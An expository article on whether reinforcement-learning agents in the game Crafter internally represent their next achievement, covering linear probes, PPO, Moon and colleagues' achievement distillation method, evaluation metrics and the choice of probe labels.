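# Testing whether reinforcement-learning agents internally predict their next reward, and how confidently

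## Sparse rewards, internal representations and probes

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program to act by trial and error. The program takes actions, receives a number called a reward when something desirable happens, and adjusts itself so that rewarded behaviour becomes more common. When the program is a neural network, training adjusts millions of parameters but produces no explanation of what they compute.

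Suppose such a network has learned a survival game in which it earns a point for each new milestone, such as its first wooden pickaxe or its first drink of water. Its internal activations may contain information about which milestone it will reach next. Researchers usually test this by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the next milestone from the activations. The test became known through *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (Moon, Yeom and colleagues, 2023), whose probe picked the right milestone in 44.9% of test states but usually gave it a low probability. Judging such a result requires knowing what the agent sees, what its network computes, and what the probe's numbers measure.

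### Basic terms

The *environment* is what the agent acts on, here a game that runs in discrete steps. The *agent* is the trained network together with the rule for drawing actions from its output. At each step, the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The *policy* maps observations to probabilities over actions. An *episode* is one run of the game, from a fresh start to death or a time limit.

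Rewards that come later count for less. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition of the *return* from step $t$:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps ahead and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent follows its policy.

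A reward is *sparse* when it is zero on nearly every step. The agent then has few signals to learn from, and each one arrives long after many of the actions that made it possible, so it is hard to work out which actions contributed to it. A game that gives its only reward at the very end is an extreme case, and Crafter is a milder one.

### Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a small, fast game modelled on Minecraft. The game generates a new two-dimensional world for every episode, so memorised action sequences are useless. Each world has 64 × 64 cells and contains grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The player has to eat, drink, sleep and fend off zombies and skeletons while gathering materials and making tools. An episode ends when the player's health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

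The agent sees very little of this world. Its observation is a 64 × 64-pixel colour image that shows the cells up to four away to the west and east and three to the north and south, with the inventory drawn underneath. It chooses among 17 actions: four moves, doing nothing, sleeping, a "do" action for collecting, eating, drinking and fighting, four that place objects, and six that each make a different tool.

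There are 22 milestones, which Crafter calls achievements. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each of them in an episode and nothing for repeats. It also gets 0.1 for every health point it regains and loses 0.1 for every point it drops. Some milestones depend on others. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the depth of the hierarchy at up to eight levels, with the diamond at the bottom, and the requirements that Moon and colleagues list give a chain of that length:

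1. collect wood
2. place a table
3. make a wood pickaxe
4. collect stone
5. make a stone pickaxe
6. collect iron
7. make an iron pickaxe (which also takes coal and a furnace)
8. collect a diamond

An agent can reach other milestones, such as drinking, eating a cow, picking up a sapling or killing a zombie, at almost any time. The dependency chart therefore narrows down the next milestone but doesn't determine it, because much depends on what is nearby. The agent also doesn't receive a list of the milestones it has already reached. A pickaxe shows up in the inventory, but a killed zombie doesn't, so a network without memory cannot determine from the current image whether killing a zombie would still earn a reward.

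Milestone rewards are sparse even for a heavily trained agent. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, recorded 10,000 episodes of such an agent, with a median length of 632 steps. Even if it reached all 22 milestones in an episode of that length, only about one step in 29 would earn a milestone reward. In practice the rewards come mostly early. In one episode they plot, the agent had nearly everything except the diamond by step 300 and found the diamond at step 610.

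### How well agents play it

Researchers report two figures. One is the average reward per episode, often as a percentage of the 22 available points. The other is Hafner's *score*, a geometric mean of the success rates $s_i$, where $s_i$ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent reaches milestone $i$ at least once:

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22} \ln(1+s_i)\right) - 1$$

The score is higher when an agent's successes are spread across milestones. In a game with two milestones, an agent that always reached one and never the other would have an average success rate of 50% but a score of about 9%. An agent that reached each milestone half the time would get 50% on both measures.

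Hafner's human baseline comes from five experts who played 100 episodes between them. They unlocked everything in only five of those episodes.

| Player | Training steps | Average reward (% of 22) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 65.0 | 50.5 |
| PPO, 2021 baseline | 1 million | 19 | 4.6 |
| PPO, larger network, 2023 | 1 million | 46.9 | 15.6 |
| Transformer world model, 2025 | 1 million | 67.4 | 27.9 |
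| Transformer world model with token copying, 2026 | 1 million | 72.5 | 35.6 |
| EMERALD, 2025 | 10 million | 76 | 58.1 |

PPO is the training algorithm described in the next subsection, and the larger network is the one that Moon and colleagues probed. The next two agents also train on episodes from a *world model*, a learned simulator of the game. The agent in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) was the first to exceed the human average reward, though it did not exceed the human score. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) improved on that agent by letting the simulator copy parts of the previous frame instead of generating each frame from scratch. Both papers used Craftax-Classic, a much faster near-replica of Crafter.

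*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) introduced EMERALD, another world-model agent, which was the first to beat the human score. Its 58.1% is not directly comparable with the scores above because EMERALD had ten times the experience and its success rates come from episodes played after training. The usual one-million-step protocol averages over all training episodes, including the early ones, when the agent plays badly. EMERALD still collected a diamond in only 0.5% of episodes, compared with 12% for the human experts.

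Agents can reach even the hardest milestones with enough training. Naderi and colleagues trained a plain PPO agent for 100 billion steps on symbolic input instead of pixels. By the end, it collected a diamond in 41.7% of episodes and ate a grown plant in 52.8%, compared with 8% for the human experts on the plant. This was a single training run, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

General-purpose language models can play too. *AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes results from BALROG, a set of games for testing such models. Gemini 3 Pro reached 57.3% of the milestones per episode and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 49.5%, though both models already have successors. Episodes lasted roughly a thousand steps at most.

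The agent behind the best-known probing result performs modestly compared with these figures. It had one million steps of experience and almost never reached iron, so the probe results apply to an agent at that level.

### The network between image and action

Moon and colleagues used an *actor-critic* network, which computes both what to do (the actor) and how much reward to expect (the critic) from one shared representation.

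1. The image, 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, enters an *encoder*: a stack of convolutional layers, which detect local visual patterns, followed by two dense layers.
2. The encoder outputs 1,024 numbers. This vector, $z$, is the latent representation.
3. The *policy head*, a single linear layer, turns $z$ into 17 action probabilities.
4. The *value head*, another linear layer, turns the same $z$ into one number, the estimated value.

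Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains all of this together. The agent plays for a while with its current policy (4,096 steps in this case). For each action taken, the algorithm estimates an *advantage* $\hat{A}$, which measures how much better things went than the value head had predicted. It then adjusts the network to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If $\rho$ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, PPO maximises the average of

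$$\min\left(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the setting used here, making a good action more likely stops increasing the objective once the action is 1.2 times as likely as before. The clipping removes the incentive for drastic policy changes based on one batch of experience. A second term trains the value head by penalising the squared difference between its output and the estimated return. After a few passes over the batch, the agent plays again with the updated policy.

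Neither term specifies which milestone the agent reached. A first drink and a first iron pickaxe both give a reward of 1 during training. If $z$ still contains information about the next milestone, it may be there because it helps the agent choose actions or predict returns, or only because it was visible in the image and the encoder kept it.

### Why the value output is not enough

The network already produces a prediction about future reward, so it might seem unnecessary to train anything further. But look at what goes into that prediction. In Crafter the value of a state $s$ is

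$$V(s) = \sum_{m}\sum_{k} \gamma^k \, P(\text{first reach milestone } m \text{ in } k \text{ steps} \mid s) + \text{health terms}$$

The sum is over all milestones $m$ and all delays $k$. Every milestone gives the same reward, so swapping the labels of two milestones leaves $V$ unchanged. $V$ is a single number that doesn't determine which milestone the agent will reach, how soon, or with what probability.

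Moon and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95. If we ignore health and any later rewards, a state where the agent is certain to reach a milestone in 28 steps has a value of $0.95^{28} \approx 0.238$. A state where it has a 50% chance of reaching one in 14 steps, and otherwise gets nothing, has a value of $0.5 \times 0.95^{14} \approx 0.244$. The values are almost equal, although the reward is certain in only one of the states, and you can't tell from either value whether the milestone is a stone sword or a cow.

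Probability and delay trade off in this way for other numbers too. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward loses half its value about every 13.5 steps, so halving its probability lowers its value as much as delaying it by that long. With a discount factor of 0.99, the equivalent delay is 69 steps. Distant milestones also add almost nothing to the value at 0.95. A certain reward 100 steps away adds only 0.006, which is as much as the difference in value between the two states above.

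A trained agent's value estimate mixes even more together, because it covers every future reward. Naderi and colleagues found that their agent's value estimates fell as its inventory filled up. When they swapped the inventories between early and late observations, the late inventory gave the lower value in both scenes for 89.1% of episode pairs. So a low value can mean that the next milestone is far off, that it is unlikely, or that few milestones are left. Health also affects the value. Their agent ended 69.0% of its episodes by walking into lava, and the predicted value was negative in most of the states just before that.

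Editing the value head's input gives more information about what its output depends on. In 95.6% of the 3,483 states that Naderi and colleagues tested, the value was higher with both a diamond in view and an iron pickaxe in the inventory than with either or both removed. This is good evidence that the value depends on whether the diamond can be collected, not just on whether it is visible. However, the method needs an edit designed for each milestone, and it ranks situations instead of predicting what the agent will reach next. Naderi and colleagues list the compression of a state into a single number as one of their agent's limitations.

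The policy head's output doesn't reliably identify the next milestone either. An action such as "make stone pickaxe" does, but only just before the agent reaches the milestone, and "move left" is compatible with nearly all of them.

### Linear probes

A probe bypasses both heads and works from $z$ directly. For each recorded state, the researcher looks up the first new milestone that the agent reached from then on, and uses it as the label. A *linear probe* then computes a probability for every possible label:

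$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wz + b), \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{(Wz+b)_j}}{\sum_i e^{(Wz+b)_i}}$$

With 22 milestones and a latent vector of 1,024 numbers, $W$ is a 22 × 1,024 matrix of weights and $b$ is a vector of 22 offsets. $Wz + b$ gives each milestone a raw score, and the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. For example, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three milestones become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

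Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the *cross-entropy*, which is the average of $-\ln p_y$ over the training states, where $y$ is the true label. If the second milestone in the example were the true label, that state would contribute $-\ln 0.245 \approx 1.41$, whereas a probability of 0.9 would contribute only 0.11. The encoder stays frozen throughout, because training it could add information that the agent's activations never contained, and the probe might succeed only by using that information.

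In effect, the probe is a third head added after the agent has finished learning. It has the same linear form as the policy and value heads, so it will miss any information in $z$ that a weighted sum of activations can't extract.

*Accuracy* is the share of test states in which the probe's most probable class is the true one. Suppose that in ten test states the next milestone is "collect wood" eight times and "collect diamond" twice. A probe that always predicts "collect wood" has an accuracy of 80%, even though it doesn't distinguish between the two milestones.

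*Macro F1* reveals this. For each class, *precision* is the share of the probe's predictions for that class that are correct, and *recall* is the share of true cases that the probe finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. For the always-wood probe, wood has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.89. Diamond has an F1 of 0, so the macro F1 is 0.44.

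A second probe that finds both diamonds but mistakes two of the wood cases for diamonds also has an accuracy of 80%. Its F1 is 0.86 for wood and 0.67 for diamond, so its macro F1 is 0.76. Both measures use only the probe's top answer and ignore the probability assigned to it, so they don't assess confidence or calibration. Moon and colleagues report accuracy but not macro F1, so a probe that failed on every rare milestone could still have produced their figure.

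## The Crafter experiment: predicting the next achievement

The probe is a small part of Moon and colleagues' paper, which is mainly about playing Crafter well within a million steps. Most earlier methods for games with dependent milestones had an explicit component for long-term planning. Some learned a world model, while others reconstructed the dependency chart and used a high-level planner to pick the next milestone for a low-level controller. PPO has no such component, and Moon and colleagues wanted to know how well it could play without one.

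### A stronger PPO agent

They kept the PPO algorithm but changed the network. They widened its convolutional layers, enlarged the latent representation from 256 to 1,024 numbers, normalised the inputs to each layer, and rescaled the value head's targets by their running mean and standard deviation. These changes raised the Crafter score from 8.17% to 15.60%. In their tests, DreamerV3, a world-model agent, scored 14.77%. It had 201 million parameters, compared with the PPO agent's 4 million. DreamerV3 earned a slightly higher average reward (10.92 against 10.32), so the two agents were about level overall.

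PPO's results on Crafter depend heavily on such details. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) reports a score of only 4.8% for PPO with an older convolutional network and different training settings, after the same million steps. The probe result therefore applies to one version of PPO. Moon and colleagues don't report a probe of the weaker version, so we can't tell whether the larger network made the next milestone easier to predict. Anyone rebuilding their agent will also find conflicting channel sizes for its three convolutional stacks. The main text gives 64, 128 and 128, but the appendix gives 64, 64 and 128.

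Memorised action sequences are useless in Crafter, so Moon and colleagues hypothesised that their agent had learned something more general, possibly including information about the milestones. They used a probe to test this.

### Where the probe came from

The Crafter analysis is modelled on *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023). The agents in that paper had to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building without vision or a collision sensor. Their only inputs were the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading. They still reached the goal in about 95% of episodes.

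Wijmans and colleagues tested whether an agent's memory, a vector of 3,072 numbers, contained information about collisions. They froze the network and trained a linear classifier to detect from the memory whether the last action had ended in a collision. The classifier was right 98% of the time in buildings that neither it nor the agent had seen. A classifier restricted to ten of the numbers still reached 96%.

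They also ran experiments that Moon and colleagues did not carry over to Crafter:

- They trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory. The overlap between the drawn and true plans averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network that they had moved along the same path.
- They copied the final memory into a second agent at the start of the same route and trained that agent to use it. Its path efficiency, a score that combines success with the shortness of the route, was 85.0%, against 62.9% for the first agent. Memory from an untrained network gave no advantage over an empty memory.

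The second experiment matters because it shows that an agent can use the stored information to act. A classifier's accuracy doesn't show that.

There is also a difference in what the two probes predict. A collision has already happened when the classifier looks for it, and the agent's recent movements are enough to infer it. The next milestone in Crafter hasn't happened yet. It depends on actions the agent has still to choose, on terrain outside its view and on where the zombies go. Even a perfect probe of a perfect representation might fall well short of 98%. (Wijmans and colleagues did also train decoders for the agent's future position, which are closer in kind to the Crafter probe.)

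### The design and the result

The experiment had six steps:

1. Moon and colleagues trained an expert agent for one million steps with achievement distillation, their own training method, which is described below. Its random seed differed from those of the agents they wanted to test.
2. They recorded episodes played by this expert, which gave them 215,578 states. From these they drew 50,000 states for training the probe and 10,000 for testing it.
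3. They labelled each state with the next new milestone in its episode, numbered from 0 to 21.
4. They passed each state through the frozen encoder of the PPO agent and recorded the latent representation.
5. They trained a linear classifier to predict the label from this representation. Training ran for 500 epochs (passes over the training set) with Adam, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.001.
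6. On the test states, they measured accuracy and the true-label probability, which they call confidence.

All the data come from episodes played by a better player than the PPO agent. The PPO agent's encoder processes scenes from these episodes, and the probe predicts what the better player went on to do.

The probe's accuracy was 44.9%, about ten times the 4.5% expected from guessing uniformly among the 22 milestones. A uniform guess is an easy standard to beat, however, because some milestones come up much more often than others. The median probability the probe gave the correct milestone was 0.240 across the test states.

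The 44.9% probe accuracy would have a sampling error of about half a percentage point if the 10,000 test states were independent, but many come from the same episodes, so the real uncertainty is larger. Moon and colleagues trained ten PPO agents for the Crafter scores but report one probe accuracy, with no spread across agents, so we don't know how much it varies between training runs.

### What Moon and colleagues inferred

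They concluded from the low probabilities that the PPO representation is not strongly correlated with the next milestone, and that the agent "may struggle to generate optimal action sequences towards a specific goal".

The first conclusion is rather pessimistic, given that the probe picks the right milestone nearly half the time. A low true-label probability can mean that the representation lacks information or that the next milestone is not yet determined. If the expert stands between a cow and a lake and is equally likely to go to either, the correct probability for each is 0.5, however good the representation is.

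The second conclusion goes further because it is about behaviour. Inferring it from a probe result requires assuming that the agent chooses actions by first representing which milestone it is heading for, which PPO doesn't require. The policy head only has to output a good next action, and the same action is often good for several milestones. For example, an agent with a tree to its left and room for a table on the grass beyond it can move left without representing whether wood or a table comes next. Training doesn't give the agent a specific goal either. Moon and colleagues didn't test whether the PPO agent's action sequences were worse in states where the probe's probabilities were low.

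They worded the claim cautiously and drew a testable hypothesis from it. If weak prediction holds the agent back, training the encoder to predict the next milestone should make the agent play better.

### Achievement distillation

The agent isn't supposed to be told how many milestones exist or which one it has just reached. The reward indicates only that it has reached a new one. Moon and colleagues therefore ruled out the obvious approach of attaching a classifier to the encoder and training both on the correct labels. Their method, *achievement distillation*, has four parts and learns about milestones without those labels.

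**Predicting the next milestone within an episode.** Suppose the agent earns a milestone reward when it takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and arrives in state $s_{t+1}$. The method represents this milestone by the change in the encoder's output:

$$\nu = \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)$$

Here $\phi$ is the encoder, and the method then rescales $\nu$ to length 1. Most of the picture stays the same when, say, a pickaxe appears in the inventory, so the subtraction ideally cancels out the scenery and leaves the pickaxe.

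A second vector, $\psi$, represents an earlier state together with the action taken there. A small network computes it from the encoder's output and the action, and the method rescales it to length 1 as well. Training then uses three items from one episode: a state-action pair, the milestone that followed it, and another state-action pair picked at random. If $\psi^+$ is the vector for the first pair and $\psi^-$ the vector for the random one, the loss is

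$$L_{\text{pred}} = -\ln \frac{e^{\psi^+\cdot\nu/\lambda}}{e^{\psi^+\cdot\nu/\lambda} + e^{\psi^-\cdot\nu/\lambda}}$$

The dot products measure similarity on a scale from −1 to 1, and $\lambda$, the *temperature*, sets how sharply the loss changes with differences in similarity. The loss is *contrastive* because it depends only on how the two similarities compare.

For example, at a temperature of 0.5, the loss is 0.26 if the correct pair has a similarity of 0.8 and the random pair has 0.2. If the similarities are swapped, the loss is 1.46. Minimising the loss moves the representation of a state towards the milestone the agent reached next and away from milestones from other parts of the episode.

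The random pair may happen to come before the same milestone as the correct one. The loss doesn't prevent this, but it does little harm. Each pair is equally likely to be drawn as the correct one, so the average loss is lowest when both are equally similar to the milestone. This is the desired result, because both pairs have the same next milestone.

**Matching milestones across episodes.** So far, the method treats "collect wood" in two different worlds as unrelated events, and their vectors may contain details of the particular forest. It must now match them as the same milestone, again without using names.

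It takes two episodes with $m$ and $n$ milestones and computes a cost $M_{ij}$ for every pairing, equal to 1 minus the similarity of the two milestone vectors. It then looks for a table of matching weights $T_{ij}$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}M_{ij} + \alpha\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\ln T_{ij}$$

The weights can't be negative, no row or column may sum to more than 1, and the total must equal the smaller of $m$ and $n$. This is a form of *optimal transport*, the problem of moving a quantity from one set of places to another as efficiently as possible. The second term, with $\alpha = 0.05$, spreads the weights out a little. The method then keeps only pairings with weights above 0.5. Since no row or column sums to more than 1, each milestone has at most one partner.

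Suppose one episode contains wood, table and cow, and the other contains wood and table. If the vectors are good, nearly all the weight goes to wood–wood and table–table, and the cow stays unmatched. But if the second episode contains wood and a drink, the drink's weights must still sum to 1, even though the first episode has no drink. The threshold removes the drink's matches only if that weight is spread over several candidates. If one wrong candidate is clearly a closer match than the rest, a false match remains.

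Moon and colleagues illustrate the matching with pairs of episodes. With the plain PPO encoder, "defeat zombie" was matched with "eat cow", and "collect wood" had no match. With the distilled encoder, identical milestones were matched with each other. These single examples don't give an error rate.

A second contrastive loss, of the same form as the first, then makes matched milestones more similar to each other than to a random milestone from the other episode.

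**Remembering the last milestone.** The third part changes the agent so that its policy and value heads receive the vector of the most recent milestone along with the latent representation of the current image. The network that computes $\psi$ also receives this vector, so the task becomes predicting the next milestone from the last milestone and the current state. This gives the agent a little of the memory it lacked. For instance, it can now tell that it has just killed a zombie, though it has no complete list of what it has done.

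The policy and value heads both depend on the encoder, so retraining the encoder could damage a working policy. Two penalties discourage changes in the heads' outputs without forbidding them. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the action probabilities have moved from those before the retraining, and the other is half the squared change in the value estimate.

Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the agent trains with ordinary PPO for eight rounds of 4,096 steps each. In the second, the encoder trains on the stored episodes for six epochs, using the contrastive losses and the penalties. This cycle repeats about 30 times over a million steps. The penalties keep the agent's behaviour roughly constant during the second phase, so most of any improvement in play has to come when PPO resumes with the changed representation.

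### Results after the training

Moon and colleagues repeated the probe on the new encoder and tested the method with another algorithm and in two other games.

| Measure | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, Crafter | 44.9% | 73.6% |
| Median true-label probability, Crafter | 0.240 | 0.752 |
| Crafter score, PPO | 15.60% | 21.79% |
| Crafter reward per episode, PPO | 10.32 | 12.60 |
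| Crafter score, QR-DQN | 4.14% | 8.07% |
| Heist score | 29.6 | 71.0 |
| MiniGrid score | 3.33 | 8.04 |

The improvement on Crafter shows up in the harder milestones. The distilled agent collected iron in just over 3% of episodes, about 20 times as often as DreamerV3. It made iron tools in roughly 0.01% of episodes, and some runs produced a diamond. The agent got further through the hierarchy of achievements, but within a million steps it still almost never reached the hardest ones.

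Unlike PPO, QR-DQN learns to predict the distribution of returns for each action and has no separate policy head, so Moon and colleagues replaced the two penalties with one that preserves these predictions. The score nearly doubled from a low starting point.

In Heist, the agent must collect coloured keys, open up to three locks in order and steal a gem. The colours of the walls and background vary between levels, which makes it harder to recognise the same event in two episodes. Moon and colleagues trained on Heist for 25 million steps and adjusted the rewards to 2 for each lock and 10 for the gem. They also built their own MiniGrid environment, with six rooms, locked doors, keys and ten milestones. Events in both games happen in a fairly fixed order, so the next milestone is presumably easier to predict than in Crafter, which gives an advantage to a method based on predicting it.

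For Crafter, they also added the parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Crafter score (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 15.60 | – |
| + prediction within episodes | 19.02 | 3.42 |
| + matching across episodes | 20.36 | 1.34 |
| + memory of the last milestone | 21.79 | 1.43 |

Prediction within episodes accounts for 55% of the total gain. With ten runs per version and standard deviations of 1.4 to 1.8 points, this first gain is about 4.6 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be noise. The other two gains are each about twice their standard error or slightly less, so the evidence for them is only suggestive. The gains might also differ if the parts were added in another order, as memory could add more to an agent without the other parts.

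### Did better prediction cause better play?

Prediction and play both improved after the change in training. This is better evidence than a correlation between probe accuracy and score across unrelated agents would be, but it doesn't show what made the agent play better.

The jump in probe accuracy from 44.9% to 73.6% is best read as confirmation that the training did what it was meant to do. Achievement distillation trains the encoder to group states by their next milestone, and the probe measures how well a linear classifier can sort states by their next milestone. If accuracy hadn't risen, the training would have failed at its own task. The test isn't entirely circular, because the probe uses the milestones' names and the training method doesn't. The encoder's groups must therefore have lined up reasonably well with the milestones that the game's designer defined. The probe receives only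 the encoder's output, so the increase doesn't come from giving it the memory vector.

The better play could have several causes besides prediction:

- **More training for the encoder.** The additional phase reuses stored episodes for six epochs, so the distilled encoder gets many more updates than the plain one from the same million steps of play.
- **Less clutter from individual worlds.** Matching milestones across episodes encourages the encoder to ignore details that are specific to one map. That would help an agent in new worlds even if it never made use of the next milestone.
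- **Additional input.** The memory vector tells the policy something that it couldn't know before.

Network size is a less likely explanation. The full method has 9 million parameters against PPO's 4 million, but most of the extra parameters are in networks the agent doesn't use when it plays. Moon and colleagues also trained a version with only 1 million parameters, which scored 17.07%, still higher than the larger PPO agent's score.

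Some evidence suggests that extra representation learning doesn't automatically help. Moon and colleagues cite earlier results for an agent that combined MuZero, a planning algorithm, with the task of predicting its own future representations. The agent scored just 4.4% on Crafter when trained from scratch. But it differs from PPO in so many ways that we can infer little from its low score about how a similar task would affect PPO.

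A more direct control would change only the training target. It would train one agent to match each state with its true next milestone, and another, for the same number of updates, to match it with a randomly chosen milestone from the same episode. If the second agent improved as much as the first, prediction wouldn't be the reason. Moon and colleagues report no such control. They also don't give probe accuracies for the two intermediate versions in the ablation, or for Heist, MiniGrid and QR-DQN. That leaves only two data points, PPO before and after the full method, for judging whether prediction and play improve together.

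Causation may also run the other way. An agent that plays better reaches more milestones, so its encoder is trained on more of the scenes that lead up to them. The plain PPO agent almost never gets iron, so its encoder has had little training in distinguishing states where the agent is about to get iron from states where it isn't. The probe will therefore do worse on those states, whatever limited the agent's progress.

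An agent can gain some of this knowledge from more experience, without any training on the next milestone. Naderi and colleagues analysed a plain PPO agent after 10 billion steps, 10,000 times as many as the agent that Moon and colleagues probed. Besides the diamond test, they ran the equivalent test for iron and a stone pickaxe, and the value estimate was consistent with the rule in 87.67% of cases. It was higher for a ripe plant than for an unripe one in 99.31% of cases. They repeated such tests on checkpoints from the whole training run and found that the value estimates began to follow these rules around the time the agent became successful at collecting the relevant item.

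An agent can learn that iron is collectable without its activations specifying whether iron comes next, so these results don't show how well a next-milestone probe would do on that agent. They do make it plausible that plain PPO can learn much of what achievement distillation teaches, but far more slowly. If so, the main benefit of distillation is that the agent learns more from a million steps. That fits what Moon and colleagues designed it for, and it doesn't require the agent to use a prediction when it acts.

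### Related and later methods

Training a system to predict the next milestone predates achievement distillation. Moon and colleagues describe HAL, a 2022 method in which a classifier predicts which milestone to pursue next and a controller then carries it out. The agent therefore clearly uses the prediction to choose its actions. However, the classifier requires information about which milestones the agent has already completed, and Moon and colleagues say the method doesn't scale to Crafter's images.

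Later work has developed the use of milestones as goals. *CrafterDojo* (2025) trains a Crafter agent to follow instructions by cutting recorded episodes wherever a new event begins and taking goals from within the resulting segments. An earlier version of this technique, designed for Minecraft, placed the cuts at random. In Crafter, random cuts often leave several tasks in one segment, because an agent can place a table, make a wood pickaxe and make a wood sword in three consecutive steps. The event-based segments resemble the stretches of an episode that share a next-milestone label. But this agent receives its goal as an input, so a probe that recovered the goal from its activations would mostly be recovering that input.

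In *CLAW*, Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) used an agent trained with achievement distillation to produce expert Crafter videos, from which another system learned to collect wood. The agent played well enough to be useful for this, but the work doesn't replicate the probe and gives no evidence about why the agent plays well.

In *Model-Free Runtime Measurement of Task-Relevant Information*, Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that tracks an agent's progress and predicts its next milestone without looking inside the agent. For Crafter, they gave the monitor the list of milestones and scored each one by the fraction of its prerequisites that the agent had met. The monitor combines these scores with a running estimate of how productive past attempts have been. At a horizon of five steps, it predicted the next milestone correctly 54.4% of the time, compared with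 22.8% for a rule based on recent progress and 21.1% for a uniform guess.

The 54.4% isn't comparable to the PPO probe's 44.9%, because the episodes and the definition of a correct prediction are different. The task must also be easier, since a uniform guess among all 22 milestones would succeed only 4.5% of the time. The monitor also starts with the dependency chart, which the PPO agent never receives. Still, without access to the agent's activations, it did more than twice as well as guessing. Much of the next milestone's predictability comes from the rules of the game and the agent's progress so far, part of which is visible in the inventory at the bottom of every image.

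## Choosing the label, the layer and the episodes

A probe's result depends heavily on the label, activations and episodes chosen before it is trained. The Crafter study used only one choice of each, and other choices could have given quite different numbers.

### The next-milestone label

Suppose an agent reaches $n$ new milestones in an episode, and reaches the $i$-th of them, $g_i$, through the action it takes at step $t_i$. Moon and colleagues define the next milestone at step $t$ as

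$$y_t = g_u, \qquad u = \min\{i : t \le t_i\}$$

Suppose an agent has its first drink at step 40, collects its first wood at step 55 and dies at step 90. States 0 to 40 have the label "drink" and states 41 to 55 have the label "wood". A second drink at step 50 would not change these labels.

States 56 to 90 have no label because no milestone follows them. Moon and colleagues used 22 classes, one for each milestone, and don't say what they did with such states. Dropping them is simplest, but it changes what the probe's probabilities mean. The probe then learns how probable each milestone is *given that another one is coming*, which can't be known at the time. If an agent has a 30% chance of reaching coal next, a 30% chance of reaching iron next and a 40% chance of dying first, a perfect probe trained this way would give coal and iron 50% each.

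A 23rd class, "no further milestone", solves this problem. It is the correct label if the agent died or reached the game's time limit. If the recording stopped mid-episode, the label is unknown and the researcher should drop the states after the last recorded milestone. The extra class may be common and easy to predict, for instance when the agent's health is low, so it's worth reporting accuracy with and without it.

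The label also gives slow milestones more weight. In the example, "drink" labels 41 states and "wood" only 15. If an agent places a table and then makes a pickaxe and a sword in the next two steps, the pickaxe and the sword label one state each. An average over states therefore depends mostly on the long waits. Recording the number of steps left until the milestone lets researchers check whether a probe works throughout a wait or only in the last few steps, when, for example, the agent is already standing in front of the tree.

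### Other targets

The next-milestone label leaves out the length of the wait. A fuller target is the joint probability

$$q(m,k \mid s) = P(\text{the next new milestone is } m \text{ and comes in } k \text{ steps} \mid s)$$

Summing over $k$ gives the next-milestone probabilities, and summing over $m$ gives the distribution of waiting times. If the total is below 1, the remainder is the probability of no further milestone. Here is an invented state:

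| Next milestone | Within 5 steps | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Collect wood | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| None | – | – | 0.10 |

Wood is the most likely next milestone, but a drink is three times as likely as wood within the next five steps. Two probes with these different targets could correctly rank different milestones first for this state.

**An event within $L$ steps.** Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a yes-or-no target. If $g_t$ equals 1 when the event occurs at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, the probe estimates the probability of at least one occurrence in the next $L$ steps, given the current state $s_t$ and action $a_t$:

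$$P(g_{t+1} + g_{t+2} + \dots + g_{t+L} \ge 1 \mid s_t, a_t)$$

For Crafter this would mean 22 separate labels for every state, including states after the last milestone. Several labels can be positive at once. In the example above, the table, pickaxe and sword labels would all be positive just before those three milestones, whereas the next-milestone label would record only the table. But positive cases are rare. With $L = 5$ and an episode of 400 steps, a given milestone has at most five positive states, so a probe that always predicts "no" is correct at least 98.75% of the time. Chung and colleagues therefore scored event prediction by F1.

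**The time until an event.** *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) presents a method for estimating the probability of each event at each future step. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues tested it on a simulated taxi that has to fetch and deliver a passenger without running out of fuel, with a 10% chance that traffic blocks any move. With 10 units of fuel, the agent would most likely pick up the passenger in steps 4–5 and deliver them in steps 9–10. With 9 units, it would most likely refuel first, and the pickup and delivery would only start from step 18.

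They calculated the probability that the episode had already ended by subtracting the probabilities of the other events from 1. Their estimates for those events tended to be too low, so the remainder was too high, and they labelled it "terminated/unknown". A probe with its own "no further milestone" class avoids that particular problem.

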